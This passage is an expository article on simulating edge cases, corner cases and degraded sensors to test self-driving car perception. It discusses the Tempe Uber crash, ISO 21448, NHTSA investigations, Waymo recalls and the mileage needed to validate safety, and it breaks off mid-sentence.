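# Simulating edge cases and degraded sensors for self-driving car perception

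## How a self-driving car perceives and what a simulator replaces

A self-driving car uses sensors and software in place of a human driver. Perception is the part of the system that turns sensor signals into a description of the road, the objects on it and their motion. Developers test perception on public roads, on closed tracks and in simulation, where a computer generates some or all of what the car would otherwise encounter. Simulation is most attractive for edge cases, which are rare situations that a car must still handle, and for sensors degraded by fog, glare or dirt, because developers cannot produce these conditions on demand on a real road or repeat them exactly. However, a simulated signal or test result may differ from its real counterpart, a problem called the simulation-to-reality gap.

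### Cameras, lidar and radar

A camera records the brightness and colour of the light that reaches it. Software can therefore read signs, tell a red traffic light from a green one and find lane markings. But a single image does not directly measure distance, and the camera depends on light from elsewhere, so darkness and low sun both degrade its images.

Lidar sends out pulses of laser light and times their return. The distance to a surface is half the round-trip time multiplied by the speed of light, so an echo that arrives after half a microsecond comes from about 75 metres away. Many such measurements a second make a point cloud, a set of 3D positions that precisely shows the shape and location of objects.

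Radar does much the same with radio waves, and the frequency shift of the echo also shows how fast an object is approaching or receding. But radar points are sparser than lidar points and outline objects poorly (*A Survey of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception for Embodied AI*, 2025).

Wei, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors*, grade how well the three hold up in difficult conditions:

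| Sensor | What it measures directly | Rain | Fog | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Brightness and colour | Poor | Poor | Medium |
| Lidar | Distance, strength of the returned light | Medium | Poor | High |
| Radar | Distance, speed towards or away from the car | High | High | High |

These grades are rules of thumb, and reviewers sometimes disagree about them. *Progressive Bird's Eye View Perception for Safety-Critical Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists poor lighting among the conditions that weaken lidar, which is surprising because lidar supplies its own light.

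Self-driving systems differ in the stage at which they fuse, or combine, data from their sensors. In early fusion, software merges the raw data, for example by projecting radar points onto the camera image with a calibration matrix, which encodes the two sensors' relative position and orientation. In feature-level fusion, which Wei and colleagues describe as the most widely used kind, a neural network encodes each sensor's data separately and then merges the encodings. In late fusion, the system produces a separate list of objects from each sensor and then reconciles the lists. The choice of stage changes how a sensor fault affects perception. In early fusion, a misaligned radar puts its points on the wrong pixels. If the camera fogs up in a late-fusion system, its list of objects is short, and the final step has to reconcile it with a longer list from the radar.

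Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues from the company's driverless operations that cameras alone are not enough and that safe driving at scale needs cameras, lidar and radar. Waymo has built its cars on that view, so it is not a neutral source, but the table supports the general point. The table also shows that combining the three sensors has a limit, because dense fog weakens cameras and lidar together and leaves radar, which provides the least detail.

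### One pedestrian, from echo to brake

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes modular driving systems, in which perception identifies objects, localization estimates the car's position, planning chooses a path, and control steers, brakes and accelerates. Between perception and planning, a tracker links detections of the same object over time, and a predictor estimates where the object will go next. End-to-end systems replace some or all of these steps with one learned model, which makes intermediate errors harder to see.

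A crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows the steps unusually clearly. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed how the software interpreted her from one fraction of a second to the next. The car had one lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, and none of them reported a fault.

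Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away, and the system classified her as a vehicle. At 5.2 seconds the lidar detected an object, which the software labelled "other". The label then switched back and forth between "vehicle" and "other", and at 2.6 seconds it became "bicycle". The software discarded an object's tracking history whenever its class changed. Without a history, it predicted that she would stay where she was, outside the car's path. When a label held for long enough, it predicted that she would travel along the neighbouring lane, as a vehicle or a bicycle normally would, and not cross in front of the car.

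At 1.5 seconds before impact, the pedestrian was partly in the car's lane, and the planner prepared to steer around her. At 1.2 seconds, the software predicted that her path would cross the car's, but by then it was too late to steer around her. The system could brake at no more than 7 metres per second squared. Stopping from 43 mph at that rate takes about 27 metres, and the car had about 22. The software then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do to avoid violent manoeuvres in response to false alarms. After that it slowed the car only gently, because the design did not allow full braking just to make a crash less severe. The human operator, who was supposed to step in, had been looking down at her phone.

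So the sensors had found her in good time, and a test that checked only for detection would have counted a success. The damage began with an unstable label, and the rules for tracking, prediction and braking each made it worse. (Uber afterwards changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes.)

Other systems have lost an object's tracking history, as the car in Tempe did, but for different reasons. In *ADPerf* (2025), a driving system under heavy computing load dropped sensor frames, and its tracker treated obstacles as gone once it had missed them for more than a second. When the obstacles reappeared, the tracker had no history for them, so the predicted paths were poor and the car replanned so often that it froze. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) removed the vehicle ahead from perception for more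 than 0.4 seconds in simulated motorway driving. The controller treated the returning vehicle as new and started emergency braking 0.6 seconds late on average, and 27.3 per cent of the runs ended in a collision. That percentage comes from one controller in one simulator.

The price of a late detection follows from simple mechanics. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, compute the braking a car would need. If the car closes on an object at speed Δv from a distance R, the object's own speed is constant, and the system takes a time t to react, the required deceleration is

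a = Δv² / (2(R − Δv·t)).

A car approaching a stationary object at 20 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, must brake at 3.7 metres per second squared if perception finds the object at 60 metres. That is firm but manageable. If perception finds it at 30 metres, the car must brake at 8.3 metres per second squared, close to what tyres can deliver on a dry road. The same formula gives the needless braking caused by phantoms, which are objects that perception reports although nothing is there. Kaul and colleagues found one phantom in a public set of recorded drives that persisted for 19 seconds about 20 metres ahead of the car. Responding to it would have slowed the car by 7.2 metres per second. Uber's one-second pause was a crude defence against such errors, and it delayed the response to a real person.

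### What a test measures, and where it applies

The usual score for a detector is average precision (AP). A detection counts as correct if it overlaps a labelled object by a set amount or lies within a set distance of one. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. With ten pedestrians in view and eight detections, of which six are correct, precision is 75 per cent and recall is 60 per cent. The detector also gives each detection a confidence score, and lowering the minimum score required usually raises recall but adds false detections. AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall, on a scale from 0 to 100. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over classes such as cars and pedestrians.

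AP does not account for how dangerous an error is. Kaul and colleagues point out that missing a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane lowers a detector's score as much as missing a car 10 metres straight ahead. In their data, between 65 and 93 per cent of errors fell below the thresholds they had chosen for a critical error. A loss of a few points of AP in rain could therefore be harmless, or it could include a missed pedestrian in the car's path.

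The rain a test needs to include depends on the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions engineers designed the system for. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) follows the industry standard SAE J3016 and lists road types, traffic, weather, lighting and geography as elements of the ODD. Uber's ODD in Tempe covered mapped routes on urban and rural roads at up to 45 mph, by day or night, in most weather except heavy rain and snow. The software enforced only the restriction to mapped routes, and the operators had to watch the weather. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a draft of the UN's global regulation on automated driving requires manufacturers to describe all these elements of the ODD.

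*Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) explains that the OpenODD format has two modes for handling conditions that a domain's description omits. A restrictive definition excludes them from the domain, and a permissive one includes them. If the description doesn't mention sandstorms, for example, a permissive definition still requires the car to cope with them, so someone has to test whether it can.

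Tests also differ in whether the car's actions have any effect. In open-loop testing, the system processes fixed inputs, usually a recording, and engineers compare its output with the correct answer. In closed-loop testing, the car's actions change what it senses next. If it brakes for a pedestrian, the next camera image shows her from further away than if it had not braked. An open-loop test could have revealed the unstable labels in Tempe, but a closed-loop test is needed to learn whether a repaired tracker would have stopped the car in time.

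Some simulators close the loop only partly. They compute new sensor data for the car's new position but let the surrounding traffic repeat its recorded movements. A recorded car will then run into the back of a test car that drives more slowly than the original did. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AETHER*, compared replayed with reactive traffic and found that replay inflated the collision rate but undercounted the collisions that the tested system caused.

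### The parts of a simulator

Simulating the Tempe pedestrian starts with a three-dimensional model of the road, the buildings, the woman and her bicycle. The model must also describe their materials, because each sensor responds to materials differently. ASAM, a standards body for automotive testing and simulation, lists surface roughness, permittivity (how a material responds to an electric field, which matters for radar) and refractive index among the relevant properties. NVIDIA's *Non-Visual Sensor Material Attributes* requires each surface to have attributes that affect lidar and radar but are invisible to the eye. It also forbids these attributes to vary over time, so a road that grows wet during a test has to be represented another way.

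The off-road simulator in *A Systematic Digital Engineering Approach to Verification & Validation* (2025) also models light and weather. It computes the direction and strength of sunlight and moonlight for the time of day, and it simulates fog, rain and snow. However, fog that a graphics engine draws for the camera affects the simulated lidar only if the lidar model accounts for it.

A sensor model is software that computes what a camera, lidar or radar would output in the virtual scene. For a camera, it projects points in the scene onto the image plane. For a lidar, it casts a ray along each laser beam and returns the points where the rays hit something. *Mind the Domain Gap* (2025) describes more detailed sensor models. The lidar in CARLA, a widely used open-source driving simulator, also weakens the signal with distance and drops some of the points, while remote sensing simulators compute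 the reflected energy from how each material scatters light.

The driving software receives these signals as it would in a real car and returns a plan or a set of commands. A model of vehicle motion then calculates where the car ends up, the other road users move, and the cycle repeats from the new positions.

Engineers often leave out the middle of this chain. In *Head-to-Head autonomous racing at the limits of handling in the A2RL challenge* (2026), one team ran several simulated race cars together and gave each one the true positions of the others as "virtual detection". This takes little computation and works well for testing overtaking, but it cannot reveal perception failures because it skips perception. To test for those, the team built a full simulation of lidar, radar and cameras.

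Developers usually describe the remaining choice, how much of the real car to include, by what they put "in the loop":

| Test | What is real | What the simulator supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Software-in-the-loop | The driving software | Surroundings, sensor signals, vehicle motion |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | The software and physical hardware, such as the car's computer | Usually the same |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | The software, the hardware and a physical vehicle | Some or all of the surroundings and sensor signals |

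The hardware-in-the-loop bench in *FaultGene* (2026) is typical of the middle row. A workstation runs CARLA and streams images from three or six simulated cameras, at ten frames a second, to a separate embedded computer. That computer runs the driving software and sends back control commands a hundred times a second. *From Code to Road* (2026) starts with software on a single machine, then moves to separate hardware, and then to a real vehicle on a test bench, whose virtual twin moves through the simulated scene. The last step exposes network delays and the slow response of real actuators, which the earlier steps miss.

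None of this makes simulated fog more realistic. The *FaultGene* bench uses a real computer, but all its images are synthetic. Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that the in-the-loop labels are not enough to tell which parts of a test are real, and they record six parts separately: the road and its conditions, the other road users, the sensing, the localization, the vehicle's motion, and the control hardware with its software. Sensing matters most when testing degraded sensors.

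There are four ways to represent a hard condition in such a chain. Physical sensor models calculate how light or radio waves travel through fog, rain or dirt on the lens. Altered recordings add an artificial disturbance, called a corruption, to real sensor data. Perception error models bypass the sensors and put mistakes directly into the simulator's list of true objects. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) catalogues such mistakes, including missed detections, phantom objects, drifting positions and delays. Learned scene generation uses a model trained on recorded driving to produce the scene and its sensor data. In *Interactive World Simulation with Cosmos for Physical AI* (2026), changing only the weather sentence in the text prompt changed both the number and the strength of the lidar returns.

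## What counts as an edge case, a corner case, a worst case or a degraded sensor

Engineers use "edge case", "corner case" and "worst case" for the situations most likely to make a self-driving car fail, but they disagree about what each term means, which can make their results hard to interpret. A developer who reports that a car passed a thousand simulated corner cases might mean a thousand rare combinations of weather and traffic, or a thousand scenes in which an earlier version of the car crashed.

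### Rare, extreme or missing from the training data

Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, distinguishes edge cases from corner cases in *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019). An edge case is a rare situation that still needs specific attention from designers, such as a unique road sign. "Rare" generally means that the design process has not captured the situation, although it will occur often enough in a full fleet to be a problem. A corner case is a combination of normal operating conditions, such as an icy road, a low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian in the roadway. Designers should expect each of these conditions, and the combination is an edge case only if it is rare and affects the car in a way that the separate conditions do not.

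DIN SAE SPEC 91381, a vocabulary for test engineers, defines edge and corner cases by parameters, such as the density of fog or the height of the sun. Kalisvaart (2021) quotes the definitions in *Topics to be addressed for edge cases*, a collection of workshop notes. In an edge case, one or more parameters challenge the system because their values are extreme, or because they are present at all. In a corner case, two or more parameters are each within what the system can handle but together form a rare and challenging condition. By this definition, very dense fog can be an edge case even in a town that has it every week. Koopman and colleagues would probably not call it one there, because they expect designers to notice and deal with a frequent problem. One workshop participant asked whether edge, corner and critical cases were synonyms.

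Machine-learning researchers mostly say "corner case", and they use it for almost any difficult input. An early paper, *Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2019), defined the term fairly narrowly as a relevant object that the software could not predict, in a relevant location. *CornerSim* (Daoud, Bunel and Guériau, 2024), which presents a tool for building test scenes in the CARLA simulator, also counts bad weather, pedestrians in disguise and failed sensors as corner cases. *First-principles Based 3D Virtual Simulation Testing for Discovering SOTIF Corner Cases* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) equates corner cases with accident scenarios, which defines them by their outcome.

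Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, propose a formal test. Let x be a new sensor reading, y its correct label, and P the distribution of readings and labels in the training data. The reading is a corner case if

P(x, y) ≈ 0.

A semantic corner case is an unfamiliar object in a scene that otherwise looks familiar, while a covariate corner case is a change in the whole sensor reading when the objects themselves are familiar. Schmidt and colleagues give the example of a model trained only on Cityscapes, a set of street images with no bad weather or aeroplanes. For that model, an aeroplane would be a semantic corner case and fog would be a covariate one.

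This definition is useful because engineers can check it against a dataset. But hardly any two camera images are identical, so the exact probability of any new image is close to zero. Schmidt and colleagues therefore have to compare images by features that a network has learned, and choose a threshold for what counts as unfamiliar. Under this definition, fog stops being a corner case once the training data include it, even if the car still cannot find pedestrians in it.

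Koopman has since moved towards the data-based view. His 2026 paper *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* defines edge cases as things under-represented in the training data. They can be ordinary, such as heavy parkas if developers recorded only in summer. He adds that, unless equipment is defective, any mistake by the car shows that it has met an edge case. That helps little in planning tests, because nobody can list such cases until the car has failed. Koopman also concedes that extra training does not always solve the problem, and cites a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help Waymo train its cars to stop for school buses.

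### One term for each property

Rarity, combination, difficulty and signal quality are separate properties, so it helps to keep a separate term for each.

An edge case is a rare situation that the system must still handle. In the 2019 definition, a situation stops being an edge case once designers have dealt with it. Keeping the name is more practical for testing, since each new software version has to pass the test again. A corner case is a rare combination of conditions, each of which may be ordinary on its own. Sensor degradation is a loss of signal quality caused by weather, light, dirt, ageing, misalignment or interference.

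A worst case is the condition within a stated range that gives a particular system its poorest result. If X is the range of conditions and S(x) is the system's score in condition x, the worst case is

x* = arg min S(x), for x in X.

"Worst case" has a precise meaning only for a named system, a range of conditions and a score. Suppose engineers test a car in fog with visibility between 50 and 500 metres. If the car pulls over whenever visibility falls below 100 metres, it may do worst at 110 metres, where it is still driving, rather than in the densest fog. The worst case might be a street full of distant parked cars that the detector misses if the score is average precision, but a single pedestrian whom it detects late if the score is based on the braking required.

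### Layers of perception corner cases

Breitenstein and colleagues created a widely used classification of corner cases for cameras. It sorts the cases by where something looks abnormal, from single pixels up to a sequence of events. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (2021) matches these levels to detection methods. *An Application-Driven Conceptualization of Corner Cases for Perception in Highly Automated Driving* (2021), by Heidecker and colleagues, extends the scheme to lidar and radar, groups the levels into layers, and adds a layer for the learning method itself. Most of the examples below come from Daoud and colleagues, and the radar examples come from *One Ontology to Rule Them All* (2022), which reproduces Heidecker's scheme.

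| Layer | Level | What is unusual | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Hardware | The state of the device | Dead pixels in a camera, low voltage in a radar |
| Sensor | Physical | The signal on its way to the device | Dirt on the windscreen, radar interference |
| Content | Domain | The appearance of the whole scene | Snow, or road signs in an unfamiliar style |
| Content | Object | A thing that training did not include | An animal or a package on the road |
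| Content | Scene | Familiar things in an unusual number or place | A demonstration that fills the street |
| Temporal | Scenario | A movement or event over time | A child who runs into the road |
| Method | – | The learned model | A sign that falls on the wrong side of a classifier's boundary |

The method layer is the hardest to picture, because a person may see nothing odd in the input. *Corner cases in machine learning processes* illustrates it with a classifier that distinguishes 30 speed-limit signs from no-passing signs. The classifier draws a boundary between the two groups, and an unusual version of one sign can land on the wrong side. Another model trained on the same images might draw the boundary elsewhere and classify that sign correctly.

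The scheme works well as a checklist. A test set of strange objects, for example, covers one row of the table and leaves out sensors and movement. The scheme is weaker as a theory of what makes perception fail. Schmidt and colleagues reduce most of the levels to their two types: pixel and domain cases become covariate, and object and scene cases become semantic. The scenario level does not fit, because a single image does not contain the information needed. For example, a driver slows down beside parked cars because a child might appear, even though no child is visible yet.

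Breitenstein's original levels also mix different causes. Daoud and colleagues, who use those levels, put dead pixels and windscreen dirt in the same category because both spoil a small part of the image. A safety engineer would treat them as different problems, since the camera with dead pixels needs repair while the one behind the dirty windscreen is working as designed. Heidecker's sensor layer separates them into a hardware level and a physical level.

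### Hazards without a broken part

ISO 21448, the standard for the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), covers hazards that arise even when every part works as designed, as with the dirty windscreen (ISO, 2022). The older ISO 26262 series covers faults in electrical and electronic systems and assumes that the car is safe if these systems work as intended. That assumption is doubtful for a car that depends on perception. In the Tempe crash, for example, no sensor reported a fault.

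ISO 21448 attributes such a hazard to a weakness in the system, called a functional insufficiency, and a condition in the scene that activates it, called a triggering condition. The weakness may lie in the specification, for instance if it omits an uncommon road sign, or in performance, for instance if a sensor's range is too short. The weakness does no harm until a triggering condition sets off a hazardous response, which can happen with no broken components. In the standard's own example, an emergency braking system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes. The triggering condition is the circumstance that leads to the mistake. The functional insufficiency is the poor accuracy of perception, so a better classifier would prevent the hazard even if the same sign were present.

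Some weaknesses lead to a hazard on their own, while others do so only in combination with another weakness. If a camera misses a stopped vehicle, a radar may still detect it, but if the software also discards stationary radar echoes, the car has no warning. A test of the camera alone would find the first weakness but could not show whether it leads to a hazard.

The standard also sorts scenarios into four areas, according to whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), the predecessor of the current standard, explains the purpose of each area, using "safe" and "unsafe" for the second distinction:

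| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: keep or enlarge | Area 2: reduce by improving or restricting the system |
| Unknown | Area 4: plays no further part | Area 3: reduce by discovering its scenarios |

Suppose a car loses sight of cyclists when its camera is dirty and the sun is low. Until someone discovers this, the scenario belongs to area 3. Once a test reveals it, the scenario moves to area 2. If engineers then fit a lens washer or make the car stop when its camera is dirty, the scenario moves to area 1. Stopping the car does not improve its perception, but the standard accepts avoiding the condition as a way to reduce risk.

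Developers can test the known hazardous scenarios in area 2 one by one, and simulation suits that task. For the unknown hazardous scenarios in area 3, they have to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), the methods ISO 21448 recommends for this include exploring real traffic and running long-term fleet tests.

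### Degraded and faulty sensors

A sensor is faulty if it no longer meets its specification, and degraded if it delivers a poorer signal than it normally would, whatever the reason. A camera with mud on its lens is degraded but not faulty, while a lidar whose light detector has lost sensitivity is both. A lidar that has shut down after a software crash is faulty but not degraded, because it delivers no signal at all.

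*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) divides the causes between the two standards. Faults in hardware, calibration and software, such as an amplifier that has lost gain or data packets that arrive in the wrong order, fall mainly under ISO 26262. Scattering by fog, dirt on a radar's cover and indirect radar echoes fall under ISO 21448. The paper calls all of these "faults", though other engineers would call many of them degradation. It also includes mixed cases. A cracked lens is a hardware fault, but it may let in moisture that condenses. Misalignment through ageing can fall under either standard, depending on the safety analysis.

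An electrical self-test can find a dead detector, but it may miss mud on a camera lens because the camera's electronics still work. To detect the mud, the car needs software that checks the image itself.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects to having two standards because developers must do extra work to keep the two sets of analyses consistent. It also finds no way to validate an ISO 26262 safety concept for noisy sensors with that standard's own measures. ISO concedes that functional insufficiencies could be regarded as systematic faults, but it keeps them separate because they need different remedies. This separation seems reasonable for mud and fog, but it is harder to defend for a sensor that slowly drifts out of alignment, because the same loss of signal could end up in either analysis.

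### Five cases

White trucks and bright skies are both common, so a white truck crossing the road in front of a bright sky is a corner case if the combination is rare, which it may not be in a sunny region. Even a camera that records both surfaces correctly can leave too little contrast for the detector to separate them. If the sun also shines into the lens and washes out the image, the camera is degraded as well.

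A life-size person printed on the side of a bus does not degrade the image either, and the detector is right, in a sense, that the picture shows a person. *3CSim* (Čávojský, Šlapak and colleagues, 2024) includes a similar simulated corner case, a video advertisement that shows a pedestrian with a soft drink. In a city where many buses carry advertisements, however, a person printed on a bus is neither a rare situation nor a rare combination. If the car brakes for the picture, it is a triggering condition, much like the road sign in ISO's example.

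The half-soiled lens at sunset is both a degraded sensor and a corner case. The car may cope with a dirty lens at noon and a clean lens at sunset, but dirt can scatter low sunlight across much of the image. ISO 21448 allows for triggering conditions that develop gradually, as the dirt and glare do. Whether this is also the worst case depends on the range of dirt and sunlight tested. A small patch of mud over the part of the image where pedestrians appear could do more harm than a larger patch over the sky.

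When a radar's radio wave bounces off a guard rail on its way to or from a real vehicle, the radar can report a second vehicle, called a ghost, where there is none. Guard rails line many motorways, so this is hardly an edge case. It would also be misleading to call the radar degraded, because it correctly timed a real echo that followed an indirect path. The ghost comes from a limitation of the sensor, and it becomes dangerous if the tracker treats it as a real vehicle and the car brakes or swerves.

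A flooded road is an edge case in most places, and Koopman uses flooding as an example of a condition far outside the training data. The sensors may all be working well, and the camera can deliver a clear picture of smooth water that doesn't show how deep it is. Even if the ODD excludes floods, the car still has to recognise the water to stop before it. If nobody specified what the car should do there, the specification is insufficient as well as the perception.

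### Hard for one car, easy for another

The white truck may be no trouble for a car with a working lidar, which measures distance and does not depend on contrast. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) describes a similar dependence on the sensor in a cruise control system whose radar has too narrow a field of view. On a curve, the radar detects a slower vehicle ahead too late. The same curve and traffic could be routine for a radar with a wider view.

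What counts as an edge case can also depend on a system's training. Koopman's team found an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had included neither rain nor construction zones. To a human driver, such clothing makes a person easier to see. The 2019 paper adds that light haze, which a person would barely notice, can also cause perception to fail. The layered classification lists a traffic jam as an anomaly, but Schmidt and colleagues point out that BMW's and Daimler's Level 3 systems, which drive themselves but may ask a person to take over, work only in traffic jams.

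A list of hard cases for one car may therefore work poorly for another car, or even for a later version of the same car. Kalisvaart's notes include a request for universal edge cases and an objection that an edge case for one vehicle model might not be one for another. Developers can more easily share descriptions of the conditions, such as the height of the sun and the share of the lens that dirt covers. Each developer then has to test which of those conditions are hard for its own car.

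Crash records show which situations are hard for people, so they can't replace such tests. Koopman and colleagues imagine an emergency braking system that works poorly on tight curves. If human drivers habitually slow down there, the records may contain few crashes on those curves, and a test list based on the records would omit the situation the system handles worst.

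## Why validation has to reach the limits of perception

Although nearly all driving takes place in ordinary conditions, four premises support also testing at the limits of perception, where the sensors barely deliver enough information to drive safely. First, serious failures cluster in rare or degraded conditions. Second, road driving meets each such condition too seldom to measure how often a car fails in it. Third, performance can collapse once a condition passes a threshold, so results from milder tests can be misleading. Fourth, one condition can impair several sensors together, so that they can no longer compensate for one another. The second and fourth premises rest mainly on arithmetic, while the first and third depend on evidence from crashes and experiments, which is patchier.

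### Where serious failures happen

Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a Tesla driver assistance system that perceives the road with cameras alone and requires human supervision. In October 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation after four crashes in reduced visibility. By March 2026 it had identified nine such crashes, one of them fatal. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. In the crashes NHTSA learned of through Tesla's responses, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

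On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the stage that can lead to a recall request. The case covers an estimated 2.4 million cars. The most recent official document, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), is a letter of 2 July that gave Tesla until 12 August to answer 24 sets of questions. NHTSA had not yet decided whether the cars have a safety defect.

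NHTSA was looking for crashes in poor visibility, so these nine cannot show that failures cluster in such conditions. The letter describes glare, fog and airborne dust as "relatively common", so the case concerns degraded sensors more than rare events.

An experiment makes it easier to separate the effects of weather, light and occlusion. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) drove a simulated car towards a stop sign at 30 mph in CARLA. They varied the cloud, rain, fog and position of the sun, and in some runs an object partly hid the sign. Five image detectors processed the camera's view in 972 combinations of these conditions. A combination passed if the detectors' average confidence reached 0.75 while the car was still at least 26 metres from the sign, its stopping distance on a dry road. A large share passed, and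 fog and a low sun (which included night) harmed detection most.

However, some of the failures that the paper describes in detail are weak evidence about the effect of weather. When a parked ambulance partly hid the sign, the detectors became confident only at 11 to 12 metres in daytime rain and at about 14 metres in clear weather, which was far too late in both cases. The detectors were also general-purpose models trained on everyday photographs, so a production system might do much better.

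On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo robotaxi came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road (in San Antonio, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?*). The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, but it only slowed down and kept going, so this was not simply a perception failure. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

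Another recall, of 3,871 vehicles, followed thirteen incidents in April and May 2026 in which Waymo cars entered freeway construction zones. In Phoenix they drove past signs marking ramps as closed, and in the San Francisco Bay Area seven cars drove between the cones that closed a lane. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the cars failed to recognise the zones, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Waymo updated the software in June and began to return to the freeways on 25 June.

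After the update, Waymo cars drove into closed freeway lanes in eleven more incidents between 1 October and 9 November, without collisions or injuries, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. California banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo withdrew freeway trips nationwide and recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles. The other recall that day concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Koopman had already criticised Waymo after the spring incidents for three quick fixes that ended in further incidents and recalls, in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*. The earlier two fixes concerned flooded roads and stopped school buses.

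Neither the recall reports nor the Tesla documents give the number of miles the cars drove in these conditions, so it is unknown how strongly the failures cluster there. But a long history of driving on public roads had not prevented Waymo's cars from driving into the flood and the construction zones.

### Too few miles

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the US research institute RAND calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. At the time, American traffic caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its own rate was no higher, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take a hundred cars, driving day and night at 25 mph, about twelve and a half years. To estimate its actual rate to within 20 per cent, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles.

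The same reasoning applies to a single hard condition. If a car fails in a proportion p of its encounters with the condition, and the encounters are independent, the probability that it gets through n of them without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of p or more with 95 per cent confidence, that probability must be no more than 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

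To show with 95 per cent confidence that a car fails in less than 1 per cent of its encounters with a condition, testers need about 300 encounters without a failure. If the car meets the condition once per million miles, it must drive about 300 million miles. A single failure raises the requirement to about 470 million miles.

A 1 per cent target is not demanding either. It allows one failure per 100 million miles. If every failure killed someone, failures in this condition alone would make the car about as deadly per mile as American drivers are in all conditions combined.

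Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver, which would include about 200 encounters with such a condition. Even if the cars had handled every one correctly, Waymo could only conclude that the failure rate in that condition was below about 1.5 per cent. The evidence would be weaker than that because the software changed during those miles, and each change could have raised or lowered the rate. The miles are also unevenly spread, and a million miles in Phoenix include very little fog. After the April flood, Waymo kept its cars away from fast roads when and where the risk of flooding was elevated. This was sensible, but it means later miles provide less evidence about floods.

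Larger fleets weaken the mileage argument somewhat. Waymo reports that its cars cover millions of miles each week. A fleet driving four million miles a week would need about a year and a half to record 300 encounters. But passengers and other road users would bear the risk during that time, and the software would probably change before the count was complete.

Tesla has treated sheer mileage as evidence of safety. NHTSA quotes a post in which the company said that its global fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, and that FSD can therefore react safely to any strange scenario, "no matter how rare". At that pace the fleet would cover 300 million miles in about a day and a half. But the half-million figure does not separate FSD's miles from those of human drivers. Even when the fleet meets a rare situation, someone has to find it in the data and establish what the car should have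 perceived before Tesla can measure how FSD would handle it. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labels had prevented it from identifying even FSD's crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes that this may have led to under-reporting.

Koopman raised a different difficulty in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018). Developers usually improve a car by fixing each surprise they meet on the road, and how well that works depends on how many kinds of surprise there are. If there are ten kinds, and each occurs once per 100,000 miles, the car meets a surprise about every 10,000 miles. After a million miles the developer has probably met all ten and can fix them. If there are instead 10,000 kinds, and each occurs once per 100 million miles, the car meets surprises at the same rate, but a million miles reveals only about 100 kinds. Fixing them all reduces the rate of surprises by 1 per cent. Koopman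 calls the second pattern a heavy tail, and it limits how much a developer can improve the car by driving and fixing.

Henry Liu and Shuo Feng argue in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024) that the rarity of dangerous events makes safety hard to learn as well as to measure. Almost every recorded mile contains no information about these events, so a model trained on those miles gets a weak and noisy signal about how to handle danger. The events also depend on many variables, such as the positions and speeds of all the road users, which makes them hard to construct by hand. One response is to use algorithms that search a simulator for rare failures.

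All of these arguments apply to driving in which hard conditions arise by chance. A developer who can create such a condition on a test track or in a simulator needs 300 encounters rather than 300 million miles of driving, provided the artificial condition is close enough to the real one.

### How a gradual loss becomes a sudden failure

If a car's performance declined steadily as fog thickened, engineers could test it in light fog and extrapolate. Even when the sensors do degrade gradually, however, the outcome may change abruptly, because a car either stops in time or does not. Vassilev and colleagues calculate the distance that a comfortable stop requires as

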